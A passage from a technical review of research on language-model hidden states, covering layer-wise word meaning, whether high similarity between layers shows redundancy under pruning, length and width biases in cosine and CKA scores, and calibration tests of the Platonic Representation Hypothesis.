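*Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest test of word meaning in a newer decoder. The study used the cosine between a word's hidden states in two sentences, taken from Llama 2, to decide whether the word had the same meaning in both. Chance accuracy was 50%. Standardisation raised peak accuracy from 60.9% at layer 6 to 63.6% at layer 11 of 32. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) summarises the study as finding a peak around layers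 6 to 8, which does not match the standardised result.

A decoder represents each word using only that word and the ones before it, so it has no useful context yet for "bank" in "the bank of the river". Liu and colleagues therefore repeated each sentence and used the word's second occurrence. Accuracy rose to 68.1%, with a peak in layer 8. With or without the repetition, accuracy declined in the upper layers even after standardisation, though it stayed above 50% in the last layer. In BERT-large, by contrast, the best layer was 22 of 24.

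The decline in Llama 2 may occur because upper layers prepare the prediction of the next token, so the current word's meaning need not stay as easy to compare. Liu and colleagues also tested the position just before the repeated word, where the next token is the word itself, and found that accuracy increased with depth. This supports their explanation, but they studied only one decoder, and a lower score could also mean that cosine similarity captures the meaning less well in the upper layers.

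Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, avoided cosine similarity by training linear probes, simple models that predict a property of a word from its hidden state. They tested 58 properties, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone, in five encoders and five newer decoders, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. The final layer never gave the best predictions for any property in any model. In *I have been poking around with LLMs*, a LessWrong post, classifiers trained on short texts such as "An apple" best recovered properties of the object from layers 2 to 7 of the 28 layers in Llama-3.2-3B.

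The loss in late layers was small, however. In the decoders, scores for predicting properties were on average 0.07 lower in the last fifth of the layers than in the best layer, on a scale where 1 is normally a perfect prediction. Tikhomirova and Wulff caution that such a drop means only that a linear probe has more difficulty reading the information, not that the information is gone.

Their baseline also affects the result. They subtracted each probe's score on shuffled labels, which ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Subtracting a negative number raises the score, so probes that did worse on shuffled labels gained more. In encoders, the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers 7% of the time with this adjustment and 30% without it. In decoders, the share was below 1% either way, and the average drop was still 0.05 without the adjustment.

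## Does high similarity between adjacent layers show that layers are redundant?

High similarity between adjacent layers is weak evidence of redundancy, because neighbouring hidden states in a residual stream would be similar even if every layer added something new. In large language models, a layer's input and output often have a cosine similarity above 0.9, especially in later layers. Many researchers infer that such a layer does little and can be removed. They are partly right, since some models can lose a quarter or more of their layers and still do well on multiple-choice tests.

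### Two similarity measures and their pruning results

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced a score called Block Influence. It is one minus the average cosine between a layer's input and its output, taken over all tokens $t$ in a sample of text:

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\cos(h_{\ell-1,t},\, h_{\ell,t})\big] .$$

They removed the lowest-scoring layers from four models, cutting about a quarter of each model's parameters, and did no further training. The models kept 85% to 92% of their average score on 13 benchmarks. Llama-2-13B lost 10 of its 40 layers. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 55.0% to 52.2% in the paper's text, but to 54.7% in its table.

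These averages make the damage look smaller than it was. On two of the benchmarks, the full Llama-2-7B did no better than guessing. It scored 33.0% on CMNLI, which has three options, and 50.0% on WSC, which has two, so pruning had no above-chance accuracy to remove. On XSum, which requires writing a summary, pruning lowered the score from 19.4 to 0.7. In a version of the model stored at lower numerical precision, removing 9 of 32 layers left MMLU accuracy at 43% but raised perplexity from 8 to 41.

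Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of consecutive layers. They measured the angular distance across a block of $n$ layers at the last token of each text:

$$d(h_\ell, h_{\ell+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\big(\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+n})\big) .$$

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. For each $n$, they removed the block with the smallest average distance, then repaired the model with a little fine-tuning. MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat until they had removed 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. When they removed more layers than that, accuracy dropped to chance.

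Performance on other tests was more sensitive to pruning. Prediction loss on web text rose steadily with the number of layers removed. In Llama-2-70B, scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (common-sense reasoning) fell with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores similarity and removes the deepest layers except the last. Models pruned this way did badly at first, but after fine-tuning they almost matched those pruned by angular distance. Much of the result therefore doesn't depend on measuring similarity.

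Researchers still infer redundancy from similarity alone. Shao and colleagues, citing both pruning studies, classified layers as idle if their adjacent similarity was above 0.95. In one of their examples, these included layers 23 to 28.

### How much similarity does the architecture guarantee?

Suppose that a layer adds an update $u$ to the stream $h$, and let $r = \lVert u\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$ be the update's relative size. If the update is orthogonal to the stream, then $h\cdot(h+u) = \lVert h\rVert^2$ and the new vector has length $\lVert h\rVert\sqrt{1+r^2}$. The cosine between input and output is therefore

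$$\cos(h, h+u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}} .$$

For $r = 0.3$, the cosine is 0.96 and the angular distance is 0.09. The formula doesn't depend on what the update encodes, which could be the answer to the question or random noise.

The result is nearly the same if the update is not orthogonal to the stream. An update of relative size $r$ below 1 can turn the stream by at most $\arcsin r$, so the cosine is at least $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or 0.954 for $r = 0.3$. A layer therefore counts as idle under a threshold of 0.95 whenever its updates are shorter than 31% of the stream's length, whatever their direction.

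Relative size tends to shrink with depth because the stream grows. Each block receives a normalised input, so its output doesn't automatically grow along with the stream. If every layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to everything before it, the stream has length $\sqrt{\ell}$ after $\ell$ layers, and the cosine between neighbours is

$$\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1}) = \sqrt{\frac{\ell}{\ell+1}} .$$

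Suppose each layer adds a vector of the same length, orthogonal to all the earlier ones, and a layer's output is the sum of the vectors added so far. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs is then 0.71 for layers 1 and 2, passes 0.95 for layers 10 and 11, and reaches 0.98 for layers 30 and 31. A threshold of 0.95 would classify every layer after the tenth as idle, although each adds as much new information to the sum as the first.

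Men and colleagues derived this growth for networks with random weights and took it as a reason to expect deep layers to matter less. But a network with random weights has not learned anything, so its high similarity can't be a sign that training left the deep layers unused. Training could offset the growth by giving later layers larger weights. However, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in most training, discourages this.

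Gahtan and colleagues divided the length of each update by the length of the resulting hidden state. The average ratio was smaller in the deeper models. It was 0.54 in Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, 0.37 in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and 0.18 in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. Orthogonal updates of these sizes would give cosine similarities between adjacent layers of about 0.84, 0.93 and 0.98.

An update that is small relative to the residual stream changes the input to later layers only slightly, because those layers normalise the stream before using it. Whether the change matters depends on how sensitive later layers are to its direction, which cosine similarity does not measure.

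### Effective depth and its reference value

A fair test of redundancy would compare a model with a stack of layers that each contribute something different. Gahtan and colleagues built such a test around effective depth, the number into which they combined their CKA scores for all pairs of layers. For a model with $L$ layers, their formula simplifies to

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(h_i,h_j)} .$$

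Effective depth is therefore one divided by the average CKA over all $L^2$ ordered pairs, including each layer paired with itself. It equals $L$ if different layers are unrelated and 1 if all layers are the same.

The reference value comes from a stack whose updates all have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and are uncorrelated with one another. After $i$ layers, the sum of the updates has covariance $i\Sigma$. A later state $h_j$ consists of $h_i$ plus updates unrelated to it, so the covariance between the two states is also $i\Sigma$. Their CKA is then

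$$\mathrm{CKA}(h_i,h_j) = \frac{\lVert i\Sigma\rVert_F^2}{\lVert i\Sigma\rVert_F\,\lVert j\Sigma\rVert_F} = \frac{i}{j} \qquad (i<j).$$

For a fixed $j$, these ratios add up to $(j-1)/2$. Summing over all $j$ and counting each pair twice gives $L(L-1)/2$, and adding 1 for each layer paired with itself brings the total to $L(L+1)/2$. Dividing $L^2$ by this total gives an effective depth of $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2.

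A 32-layer stack in which every layer does unrelated work thus has an effective depth of 1.94. Dividing by 32 would suggest that the stack uses 6% of its depth, which is false by construction.

Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen models. The table groups them by family and shows how far their effective depth falls below three references. A negative gap means the layers are more diverse than the reference. The second reference also matches each model's update sizes and starting state, and the third adds the measured similarity between updates.

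| Models | Layers | Effective depth | Gap below $2L/(L+1)$ | Gap with sizes and start matched | Gap with update similarity also matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (5) | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 23–28% | 35–59% | −15 to −39% |
| OLMo-2 (3) | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 40–41% | 62–68% | −6 to −9% |
| Qwen3.5 (5) | 24–64 | 1.07–1.35 | 31–44% | 63–77% | −3 to −28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.48 | 24% | 41% | −40% |
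| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.53 | 21% | 17% | −44% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 2.29 | −17% | 49% | −89% |

Fifteen of the sixteen models fall below the first reference, so their layers are more alike than accumulation alone would make them. Matching the update sizes and the starting state does not eliminate this difference, which rules out a dominant embedding or a few oversized updates as the main cause. Adding the measured similarity between updates reverses the sign of the difference in every model. The extra similarity therefore comes largely from updates that resemble one another, though real hidden states are more diverse than this simple reference predicts.

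High CKA between two layers' updates does not show that the layers do the same work. In the six models with published values, the average CKA between updates of adjacent layers ranged from 0.60 to 0.85. But CKA ignores rotations and signs, so it would be exactly 1 even if the second layer subtracted everything the first had added.

Gahtan and colleagues also compared trained models with randomly initialised ones. Effective depth divided by the number of layers differed by at most 0.018 between the two, and they concluded that the architecture largely sets this ratio's order of magnitude. But dividing by the number of layers makes real differences look small. For the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B, the ratios of 0.045 (trained) and 0.063 (random) correspond to average CKAs of 0.93 and 0.66. In Llama-3.1-8B, training had the opposite effect, lowering the average from about 0.9 to 0.7. Similarity can therefore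 be high before training, and training can change it considerably in either direction.

To test whether the residual stream itself keeps effective depth low, they trained a 12-layer model in which each block first multiplied the stream by a factor $\gamma$. A factor of 0.75 made no difference. Factors of 0.5 and 0.25 raised effective depth, but those models hardly learned anything. The experiment supports the proposed cause, but it used a tiny model and two or three runs per setting, so it doesn't show how far the explanation applies to large models.

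### Why did Gemma-3-12b change sides?

Gemma-3-12b was the only model above the reference, but when Gahtan and colleagues normalised each token's vector, all sixteen models fell below it. Removing the top principal component gave the same result. When they used only the second token, all the models except the six-layer Pythia-70M were below the reference. Massive activations therefore affect the size of the gap between the models and the reference but do not create it.

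In Gemma-3-12b, the first token's vector is unusually long in some layers, peaking in layer 7. A plausible explanation for the model's effective depth is that the text averages in these layers vary with text length, unlike those in other layers. This would happen if the first token had nearly the same vector in every text, because it makes up a larger share of the average in short texts. The variation would lower the CKA between the two groups of layers and raise effective depth. It would not explain why Llama-3.1-8B, whose first token has a far longer vector, stays below the reference.

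The underlying cause remains unknown. When Gahtan and colleagues disabled the normalisation of queries and keys in the trained model, the anomaly grew from 17% to 47% above the reference. Neither an untrained 4-billion-parameter Gemma nor small, briefly trained versions showed the anomaly. The researchers suggest that it depends on scale, long training or something specific to the released models.

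Gahtan and colleagues reject the conclusion that models waste most of their depth. They also don't propose effective depth as a measure of capability or a guide to pruning. When they used it to choose individual layers to remove, it did worse than Block Influence.

### Adjacent layers that oppose each other

Comparing layers' updates instead of their hidden states avoids the similarity that comes from the shared sum. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, computed the cosine between the updates of different layers at the same token, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, the average cosine between the updates of adjacent layers was about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 in some cases. This pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Updates of layers further apart were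 mostly orthogonal or positively related. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show the pattern.

Patrawala and colleagues measured a baseline for this claim by computing cosines between one layer's update at one token and the next layer's update at a different token, using layers 4 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. These cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so a value of −0.2 lies about six standard deviations below the mean. Cosines between random vectors with 4,096 coordinates would have a standard deviation of only 0.016, so the usual theoretical baseline would have exaggerated the result. The measured spread is wider because most of the variance in the updates lies in 500 to 800 directions.

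Pairing different tokens controls for directions that a layer always favours, but not for each layer reading a stream that contains the previous update. Patrawala and colleagues acknowledge that both baselines wrongly assume independence. However, the opposition was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and visible after 21%, so the architecture alone does not produce it. When they artificially enlarged one layer's update, the next layer's opposition to it also increased, almost linearly.

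They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this idea. Whatever the explanation, opposing updates make high similarity weaker evidence that layers do little. Suppose two successive updates are each 0.3 times as long as the residual stream vector and orthogonal to it. If the updates are also orthogonal to each other, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after both layers is 0.921. If the cosine between the updates is −0.2, that similarity rises to 0.935, so the layers look slightly more redundant because the second partly undoes the first.

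### What happens when researchers remove layers?

Removing a layer and measuring the damage tests its function directly. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* did this for single layers of Mistral, Pythia and OLMo on ten datasets and found some correlation between the cosine score and the loss of accuracy. It also reports that judging a layer's relevance by cosine similarity was wrong in 93.8% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a correct judgement means giving a layer its exact rank among 28, a random order would be wrong 96.4% of the time. The individual errors are better evidence against the cosine score, since some layers with low scores were critical.

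*Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) finds that similarity is useful but incomplete evidence of redundancy. It measured coordination, meaning how much one layer's computation depends on another's, and found that similar layers tended to be less coordinated. In Pythia models, removing a block with high CKA and removing one with low coordination led to perplexities within 8% of each other in 10 of 15 comparisons. But the paper concludes that neither property guarantees that a block can be removed safely.

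*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) ranked layers by how they propagate small errors. Removing four layers by this ranking gave lower perplexity than removing four by Block Influence, although Block Influence seemed to preserve performance on specific tasks better. The error-based ranking tended to select middle layers for removal, while Block Influence tended to select deep ones. Which layers are redundant therefore depends partly on what the pruned model is used for.

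The same paper reports that removing four random layers from Mistral gave perplexities from 8.7 to 134.7 across three attempts. A model can still work after losing randomly chosen layers, so one good result from choosing layers by similarity is not enough to validate the measure. Removing layers from the end raised perplexity to 62 in Mistral and 2,467 in Qwen. Losing the last layer may partly explain this, since Men and colleagues found that removing it alone raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4, mostly because of that layer's feed-forward block.

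Block Influence is also less reliable in newer models. In *SimDiff*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed layers by cosine similarity and found that Llama-2-7B deteriorated gradually, while Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed abruptly after a certain number of removals. When they added the squared length of each update to the score, Llama-2-7B kept 91.4% of its performance with a quarter of its layers removed, compared with 88.5% for Block Influence.

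That improvement comes entirely from one of the ten benchmarks. On WSC, the model pruned with the new score reached 60.6%, far above the original model's 37.5%. On the other nine, Block Influence averaged 44.0%, compared with 43.0% for the new score. The abrupt collapses are therefore stronger evidence against cosine similarity than the comparison on Llama-2-7B is.

### Late layers that work independently

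Csordás and colleagues offer a better explanation of why models tolerate the loss of late layers. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten GSM8K problems, and found that the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The steady growth of the stream would not by itself produce such a sudden drop.

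They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them substantially, but skipping one in the second half had little effect. Yet late layers mattered about as much as early ones for predicting the next token. In another version of the experiment, they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half then had almost no influence, apart from a few near the top.

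Skipping a redundant layer would leave the output unchanged. These late layers change the output but hardly affect one another, so removing one does not disrupt a long chain of computation. This fits the pruning results, in which multiple-choice accuracy holds up at first while prediction loss rises steadily. It also supports a narrower redundancy claim, that many late layers make separate adjustments to the current prediction and that some tasks can do without several of them.

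Csordás and colleagues argue that deeper models mostly spread the same computation over more layers. The model did not rely more on late layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions with more reasoning steps, in samples of 20 examples per level. They also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best.

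The linear maps are weaker evidence than the skipping experiments. The prediction error was measured as a fraction of the hidden state's total length, so directions with large values dominated it. A new computation in the larger model could take up a small part of the residual stream and barely change the error, just as an important update may barely change the cosine similarity between two layers.

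## Do languages and models converge in the middle layers?

The linear maps between two sizes of Qwen 2.5 test one case of a broader claim, that different representations of the same thing end up alike. Researchers argue that a multilingual model's hidden states for a sentence and its translation become similar in the middle layers, and that separate models represent the same inputs more similarly as they become more capable. The best evidence for both claims comes from checking which inputs lie closest to one another. The size of a cosine or CKA score is much weaker evidence, because it also depends on text length and vector width.

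### Averages of longer texts are more alike

In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar derive how mean-pooled cosine, the cosine between two texts' averaged hidden states, depends on length. They treat each hidden state as the shared mean $\mu$ plus noise that is independent from token to token, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. Averaging $n$ tokens leaves $\mu$ as it is but divides the variance of the noise by $n$. For two unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is

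$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2} .$$

With one token each, the formula reduces to the random-pair baseline, $1/(1+\rho)$. Mitra and Kumar also simulated random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, a mean of length 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, so $\rho$ is 40.96. The table shows the formula's results for these values and for a layer with a baseline of 0.6, as in the middle of GPT-2.

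| Tokens in the two texts | Simulated vectors | Layer with a baseline of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.02 | 0.600 |
| 30 and 30 | 0.42 | 0.978 |
| 30 and 100 | 0.55 | 0.986 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.71 | 0.993 |
| 100 and 333 | 0.79 | 0.996 |

Single tokens in the simulation are almost unrelated, yet averages of 100 tokens have a cosine of 0.71. Nothing about their content has changed.

Mitra and Kumar's formula doesn't support their claim that the effect grows with anisotropy. A more anisotropic layer has a smaller $\rho$, and in the last column the averages are so close to 1 that length barely changes them. The absolute effect is largest when the baseline is low but not zero. A tiny effect can still explain most of the variation in a dataset if little else makes the scores differ.

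### Does length make Python look central?

Some researchers have argued that code models process other programming languages through Python, much as multilingual models are said to process other languages through English. Mitra and Kumar tested this on 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They defined Python proximity as a language's similarity to Python minus its average similarity to the other languages, averaged over the middle half of the layers. They tried to predict this proximity from the length ratio, which is the token count of the shorter version divided by that of the longer one.

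Length ratio alone explained 72% of the variance in CodeLlama-7B, 75% in its Python-specialised version, 67% in CodeLlama-13B and 52% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Adding the depth of the programs' syntax trees and the share of common tokens raised these figures by at most one percentage point. In Mistral-7B, length ratio explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German translations.

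From these results they conclude that Python looks central because its programs have fewer tokens. The formula implies the opposite. Similarity rises with the length of both texts, so a compact language should look less similar to the others. If the Python version has 30 tokens and the other three have 100 each, the simulated values give Python a cosine of 0.55 with each of them, while they have 0.71 with one another. For longer texts, Python's similarity to another language differs from that between two other languages by approximately

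$$-\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\frac{1}{p}-\frac{1}{\ell}\right) ,$$

where $p$ is the number of tokens in the Python version and $\ell$ the number in each of the others. This is negative whenever Python is shorter.

The regression still fits the formula, because the disadvantage shrinks as Python's length approaches that of the other languages. Length can therefore explain why Python proximity varies across problems, but not why Python would be closer than other languages on average. If Python does measure as closer, the true effect is probably larger than measured. The same reasoning applies to English.

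The length ratio is also a poor summary of the effect, which depends on how short each text is. In the simulation, one text always had 100 tokens and the other had between 100 and 333, so by the formula the cosine should rise as the lengths become less equal. In the code data, similarity rose as the lengths became more equal.

A French sentence much longer than its English counterpart may also be a looser translation, in which case some of the 23% reflects a real difference in meaning. Comparing unrelated sentence pairs with the same two lengths would control for this directly.

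### Is CKA a better test for languages?

Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA instead, computed on the tokens that occur in both texts. In CodeLlama-7B, this reduced the variance explained by their three predictors from 72% to 13%, and the standardised coefficient for length ratio changed from +0.86 to −0.37. In Mistral-7B, length explained less than 1% of the variance. The average CKA in that model was 0.9997 for both language pairs, which they interpret as nearly complete convergence between languages.

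That number is doubtful for several reasons. A sentence pair needed only three shared tokens to be included. Ten vectors with 4,096 coordinates are likely to be nearly at right angles, even if they are random. The table of their dot products then has large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, in any model and any language. CKA compares two such tables, so it can be close to 1 for unrelated texts. For two independent sets of ten random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the expected CKA is 0.998.

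The paper's CKA formula also omits the centring step. Without centring, a large shared mean makes all the dot products similar and pushes the score towards 1. Mitra and Kumar argue that CKA ignores the shared mean because invertible linear maps don't change the score. But only rotations and uniform rescaling leave linear CKA unchanged, and adding a mean isn't a linear map, so only centring removes the shared mean.

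Massive activations are a third possible cause. Mistral 7B also has them at punctuation marks, which English and French sentences share. If one shared token has an enormous vector in both sentences, it determines both tables of dot products, even after centring.

The results for code add to the doubt. Average CKA between Python and the other languages was 0.65 in CodeLlama-7B and 0.997 in CodeLlama-13B. A difference in outliers seems a more likely explanation for this gap than a difference in how the two models relate programming languages. The paper doesn't report the CKA of unrelated sentences, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

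### Which claims about languages does this affect?

Mitra and Kumar say that four earlier studies relied on mean-pooled cosine, including Wendler and colleagues' study of Llama 2. This is doubtful for at least some of them. According to Shao and colleagues, the evidence from Wendler and colleagues was words decoded with the logit lens, which requires neither averaging nor a cosine. Mitra and Kumar note that a second of the four studies also used the logit lens, and the term appears in the title they cite for a third. The length problem doesn't affect evidence from decoding, though decoding has its own difficulties.

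Shao and colleagues computed cosines between the hidden states of the last token, so the formula for averages doesn't apply to their middle-layer plateau. Length can still affect cosines without averaging. Mitra and Kumar used CLIP, a model for images and text, to compare captions of different lengths with one fixed image of random noise. Length explained 21% of the variance in cosine when a single token represented each caption, but less than 1% when they averaged the caption's tokens.

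The translation search by Hämmerl and colleagues gives better evidence that languages share content. Hidden states from layer 8 of XLM-R often matched a sentence to its correct English translation. A direction common to all sentences can't produce such matches, because it raises the scores of wrong candidates as much as the score of the right one. But the search covered only layer 8, so it doesn't show that similarity peaks in the middle layers.

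### The Platonic hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) makes a bolder claim about separate models. It proposes that networks trained on different data, even on images and text, converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. Its main evidence is the overlap of near neighbours. Take 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For image $i$, find the 10 most similar images according to a vision model, $N_A(i)$, and for its caption, the 10 most similar captions according to a language model, $N_B(i)$. Neighbour overlap is the average share of items the two lists have in common:

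$$\mathrm{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k} ,$$

with $n = 1{,}024$ and $k = 10$. Two random lists would overlap by $k/(n-1)$, or about 1%. The overlap between vision and language models was higher for more capable language models.

The paper first measured alignment with CKA, which showed only "a very weak trend of alignment between models". *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that the trend was limited to neighbour overlap. The original evidence therefore covers only which inputs are neighbours, not the whole representation that the hypothesis describes.

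The usual similarity score for two models is the highest value over all pairs of layers. It can show that some layer of one model resembles some layer of the other, but not that those layers are in the middle.

### Wide vectors inflate CKA

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models can look more alike just because they have wider vectors and more layers. The effect of width follows from the CKA formula. Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ contain independent random values with mean 0 and variance 1, for $n$ inputs and $d$ coordinates. Each of the $d^2$ entries of $Y^\top X$ is a sum of $n$ random products, so its expected square is $n$, and

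$$\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2 \approx n d^2 .$$

The matrix $X^\top X$ has $d$ diagonal entries close to $n$ and about $d^2$ other entries with an expected square of $n$. Its squared size is therefore about $dn^2 + d^2n = nd(n+d)$, and the same is true of $Y^\top Y$. Dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d} .$$

Two unrelated representations with 4,096 coordinates each have an expected CKA of 0.8 on 1,024 inputs. With 768 coordinates each and the same number of inputs, the expected CKA is 0.43. With 4,096 coordinates and ten inputs, it is the 0.998 mentioned above.

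The bias also affects representations that are related. If the true CKA is $c$ and the chance level is $b$, the measured value in this idealised case is about $b + (1-b)c$. When $b = 0.8$, a true value of 0.25 appears as about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of inputs, widening such representations drives the measured CKA to 1 whatever its true value.

Real hidden states have a lower chance level because their variance is spread unevenly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its exact value, the average CKA over all shufflings of one model's inputs:

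$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{P_X P_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad P = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} ,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components of the sample. $P$ is the effective number of dimensions. It is $k$ if the variance is spread equally over $k$ directions and 1 if a single direction has all of it. The artificial layer with one extreme coordinate has an effective dimension of only 3.4, despite its 768 coordinates. Two unrelated layers of this kind would have an average CKA of 0.003 with 1,024 inputs. An extreme coordinate can thus almost eliminate the bias from width while making the score depend on that coordinate alone.

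Neighbour overlap avoids the problem, since its chance level depends on $k$ and $n$ but not on the number of coordinates.

### The best of many layer pairs

Taking the highest score over all layer pairs adds a second bias. Two 2-layer models have 4 layer pairs, while two 128-layer models have 16,384. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 4 would be about one standard deviation above the average, and the highest of 16,384 would be about four above it. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller.

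Random fluctuations in CKA are also small. Shi and colleagues show that with 1,024 inputs, a bias-corrected version of CKA varies between shufflings with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. Differences in chance level matter more, because layers with many effective dimensions score high even for unrelated inputs and are therefore more likely to have the maximum score.

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and selection together with a permutation null:

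1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, using the same order in every layer of the language model.
3. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest. Repeat this with, say, 500 different shufflings.
4. Sort the observed maximum and the 500 shuffled ones, and take the 476th of the 501 values as the threshold $\tau$. About 5% of the values lie above it.
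5. Rescale the observed maximum $T$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1:

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right) .$$

In the example above, the measured CKA is 0.85 and the threshold is close to 0.8, so the calibrated score is about 0.25, the true value. Shuffling preserves each model's vectors, including their width and outliers, and breaks only the link between images and captions. Using the same shuffled order for all layers also preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. In simulations with unrelated data, calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still produced scores that rose with depth.

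### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 12 language models and 17 vision models, which form 204 pairs. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Bias-corrected CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
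| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Measures that depend on all distances or dot products lost much of their trend, while neighbour overlap hardly changed. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that uses only very close points but depends on their exact distances. After calibration, it showed no significant alignment for most pairs. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those inputs are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

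Calibration weakened the trend in global similarity but left a correlation of 0.45. All 204 pairs remained significantly more similar than chance on the global measures too, most of them at about $p = 0.002$, the lowest value that 500 shufflings allow.

The result for bias-corrected CKA is puzzling because the metric's chance level is already zero in every layer, so calibration should barely change the order of the models. Shi and colleagues found the expected small effect, with trends changing by 0.06 or less. They measured trends within model families rather than across all models, which may explain part of the disagreement, but not why calibration had a large effect in one study and almost none in the other.

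### Did calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues object that calibrating a maximum score across layer pairs can remove a trend. The layer pair with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, but it may not be the pair with the highest observed score. Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger model's is 0.45 with a threshold of 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.21, so the larger model looks less aligned. This penalty is unfair if the 0.45 came from a layer pair with a chance level of only 0.05.

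They tested this on four model families, using the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over vision models.

| Model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The threshold followed the highest chance level in all four families. The trend remained after calibration in Pythia, where the observed score rose by 0.024 for each doubling of model size and the threshold rose by 0.006. When Shi and colleagues compared layers fixed in advance, in the middle of the network or at the end, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any family.

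This is a good reason to treat global convergence as undecided. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on three model sizes, too few for statistical significance. Shi and colleagues also had not predicted that, in LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum would also reverse the trend, so the order of the two steps can't be the whole explanation.

The middle-layer results also depend on preprocessing. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* capped extreme values in the vectors and normalised their lengths. With both steps, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the chance level. With length normalisation alone, they were −1.00 and −0.92. A few extreme coordinates probably cause the reversal, since capping changes only the largest values. Neighbour overlap is evidently sensitive to outliers, although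 it is insensitive to width.

### Is the agreement only local?

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap considers only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances. To separate these two differences, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all inputs with the smallest possible total length of links. Two models agree if their trees link the same pairs of inputs, regardless of the lengths of the links.

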